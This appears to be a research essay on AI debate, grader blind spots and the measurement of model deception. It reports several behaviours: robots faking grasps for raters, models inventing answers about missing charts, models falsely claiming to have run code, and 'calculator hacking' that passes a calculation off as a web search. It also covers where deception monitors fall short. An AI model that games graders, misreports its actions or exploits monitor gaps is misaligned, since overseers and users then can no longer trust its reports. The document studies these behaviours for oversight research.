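Debate may have succeeded in the story experiments because software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this by removing the quotations and leaving only the arguments. The judge became less accurate, because a debater arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they instead removed the arguments and left only the quotations, the judge became more accurate than it had been with both, so the arguments had, on balance, helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results hold only where debaters can provide verified evidence, since otherwise a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

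Quotations can only be part of the explanation, because consultants had the same quotation tool and their judges did worse. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted more of the story than the debaters did, 5.8% compared with 3.5%, but they left out the passage that would have counted against them. An opponent has a reason to find that passage, and the possibility that it will be quoted makes it risky to lie even about passages that nobody quotes, as with the single pixel in the cat-and-dog game. Debate in these experiments needed both a reliable way to show evidence and an opponent with a motive to use it.

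A judge may learn nothing from a debate without checkable evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result is never revealed. One debater says heads and the other says tails, whichever way the coin landed, so the judge can only guess. A debate about a photograph the judge can't see would be just as uninformative if one model could describe nonexistent raspberries as convincingly as another described the real strawberries.

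Current models often fall short of that, which may be why Adhikari and Lapata's judge did better than guessing. A false description may contradict itself or fail to explain a detail that both debaters accept, and GPT-4's difficulty in arguing for wrong answers shows how much a judge can gain when the dishonest debater lies badly. But training rewards convincing lies if the judge cannot detect them. The critics that invented quotations did so even though the judge had the full text, and a judge without it would have had even less protection.

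Even verified evidence can mislead if debaters select which true statements to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that requiring each report to be accurate does not control what else the exchange conveys. An honest opponent can correct a misleading selection, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple forms of debate assume the debaters will really oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The opponent also needs to have the missing evidence. If two debaters had both relied on the archive search that reported 20 documents instead of 4,772, neither would have had any reason to object.

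Where the evidence exists, the debaters can point the judge to it instead of describing it. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving a blind judge partial access to the image. In the dispute over the fruit, an opponent could mark the part of the photograph that shows the tablecloth. A judge that can read images would then need to examine only that part, though it would still have to tell a strawberry from a raspberry.

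## Records from systems in training and in use

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with an early form of RLHF, in which people compared pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

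The raters could not easily judge depth from the video. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. The grading gap probably caused the behaviour, because the robot's only reward came from a model of the raters' choices, and the lines changed what the raters could see. The post gives no figure for how often the raters mistook the false grasp for a real one.

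The training method probably made this mistake harder to catch. The system showed raters the clips its reward model was most uncertain about and had them compare those. If raters consistently preferred the false grasp, the reward model would have become more certain about it, and the system would have shown it to them less often.

### Answers about missing images

Later records concern language models, and the cause is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, describes three tests. The developers removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, gave models browsing tasks with broken tools, and gave them coding tasks with obstacles that made the tasks impossible. The table shows how often the developers classed responses as deceptive for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

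| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI suggests that models can learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because an answer that fools the grader earns a high reward. It adds that some deception may come from text used in earlier training. Its discussion of these results does not describe what o3's graders could see, so it is plausible but unproven that graders perceiving less than o3 contributed to them.

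A model could learn to guess even when the grader has the right answer, if the grader lacks information about what the model received. When a chart fails to load during training, picking one of four options at random earns the reward a quarter of the time. Admitting that the chart is missing earns nothing unless the grader also has that information and gives credit for the admission.

As a remedy, OpenAI supplied that knowledge during GPT-5's training by disabling tools or removing important content from requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The large drop in deceptive answers suggests that the reward matters a great deal, but GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, and the three tests closely resemble the new training tasks. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline questions they can't answer.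 GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

The problem partly returned in a later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the model was at first more willing than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict instructions, such as to output only an integer, which the model followed instead of declining to answer. This explanation involves a conflict between two goals and could hold even if the grader missed nothing. However, a bare answer such as "7" would be especially hard for a blind judge to assess.

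### Claims about running code and searching the web

The GPT-5 card also reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had finished tasks when it had not. Halstead and Westover document a similar problem in o3-mini, a smaller model. They asked it for the result of some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when such requests were difficult, the model often claimed to have done this even though its private reasoning showed that it knew it had not.

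A grader that saw only the final message could check the result against an answer key, but could not tell whether the model had followed the algorithm. Halstead and Westover suggest that the behaviour might result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before they answer. This explanation is a conjecture, and they also offer other hypotheses and propose experiments to distinguish between them.

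Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this habit calculator hacking. Someone who saw only that the model had used the browser might believe that a search supported the answer, but the text sent to the browser would show a calculation.

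OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the paper, classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking. This implies that training rewarded the pretence, but neither the paper nor the summary describes the reward or what the grader saw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at what the model gained. The grader might not have seen the text sent to the browser. It might also have seen that text and given credit for any use of the tool, in which case more evidence would not have helped.

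None of these records includes a second training run with a better-informed grader, which would separate the effect of the grading gap from other causes. The robot hand case comes closest, because the developers changed what the raters saw and the behaviour stopped.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

OpenAI has also measured deception in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using a second model that reads the first model's private reasoning. This monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In test traffic before release, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 1.6%. These rates include both minor and more serious deception.

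Williams and colleagues give separate rates for narrower categories. Their graders were GPT-5 models that could read the full reasoning behind each response. The table shows flagged responses per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presents a claim as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
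| Claims to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI judged from pre-release tests that very significant increases in bad behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Yet false reports about tools and calculator hacking each became about three times as common as with GPT-5.2. Both remained rare, with about one response in 480 containing a false report about a tool. Part of the increase may be due to changes in what users asked, since Williams and colleagues found that rates for the same model often varied considerably from week to week.

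The behavior in the second row could hardly have been measured without access to the reasoning. By definition, the response presents something as true and the doubt appears only in the reasoning, so a judge that reads only the response may find nothing wrong with it. The rates describe what the models did, but they don't show what the training judges accepted or how many users noticed.

### Why recorded cases do not give an error rate

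An error enters the record only if someone detects it. Fifty recorded cases could be 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000, and the records alone don't show which. The problem is worst for confident undetected errors, because the most successful ones leave no record. If the robot had found a pose that still looked like a grasp with the white lines in place, the case might never have become a well-known example.

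Better detection can also make one kind of model look worse than another. OpenAI points out that models without readable reasoning may deceive users in similar ways, but that their deception is much harder to study. A model with readable reasoning may therefore have more recorded cases of deception simply because investigators can find them. Likewise, a developer that searches its traffic and publishes the results will have a longer record than one that does neither.

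Monitoring systems have the same bias towards familiar errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents inside the company from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that the developers had labelled level 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated trials.

The developers then tested how the monitor might handle misbehaviour that nobody had thought to describe. For each known category, they removed all or nearly all of its description from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. Under the review process at the time, most of these cases would probably not have reached a person. OpenAI was developing further stages to pass on unusual cases with lower ratings.

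### What an audit with full access could estimate

An audit avoids most of the selection problem if it samples outputs at random, including ones no monitor flagged, and regrades them with the evidence the first judge lacked. Checking only flagged outputs can reveal false alarms but not misses.

The GPT-5 monitor shows why both checks matter. On an internal test set, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive and that it found 84% of the deceptive ones. The first figure depends on how many deceptive responses the test set contained, so it may not hold for ordinary traffic. If the monitor finds a share R of deceptive responses and wrongly flags a share F of honest ones, and it flags a share f of all responses, then the true share of deceptive responses is

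p = (f − F) / (R − F).

For GPT-5, f is 2.1%. If R is 84% and the monitor never raises a false alarm, p is 2.5%. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, p falls to 1.3%. In these two cases, the monitor would miss about 200 to 400 deceptive responses in every 100,000 responses. A random check of 1,000 unflagged responses would find, on average, only two to four of them, so a precise estimate would require a much larger check.

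Finding a new kind of error is harder than counting a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold in advance. They assumed their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Misbehaviour that occurs 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations should appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind, but their main evidence that it would detect one is that it would have caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common. Random sampling is also a poor way to find very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million.

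An audit before release has to imitate ordinary use. Williams and colleagues did this by replaying earlier conversations and having the new model write the next response. This made the tests much harder to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. But the replay did not reproduce tools faithfully. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, while the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real system.

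Even these auditors lacked some of the evidence. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, which probably include many cases where a model misreports a document. OpenAI removes identifying details before it replays conversations, to protect privacy, and in the GPT-5.5 card it says it suspects that this leads graders to label too many claims as fabricated.

Outside auditors usually have even less access, because companies keep the models' full reasoning private. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by using public conversations to predict rates of deception and similar misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate how common such behaviour is, even if they misjudge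 which responses show it, because false alarms and misses can cancel out in a total.

Full access doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. OpenAI used a grader with web access to check facts in ChatGPT's answers, and people agreed with it on only 75% of claims. The developers examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest and complete, which may not remain true of future models.

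To measure how often a judge confidently accepts wrong outputs during training, a developer could save the judge's verdicts along with everything the policy received. The developer could then use that evidence to regrade a random sample of the confident acceptances and estimate the share that were wrong. Estimating the share of all wrong outputs that the judge confidently accepted would also require sampling the outputs it rejected or was unsure about. Repeating the audit at several points in training would show whether the policy was learning to produce errors that the judge could not see.
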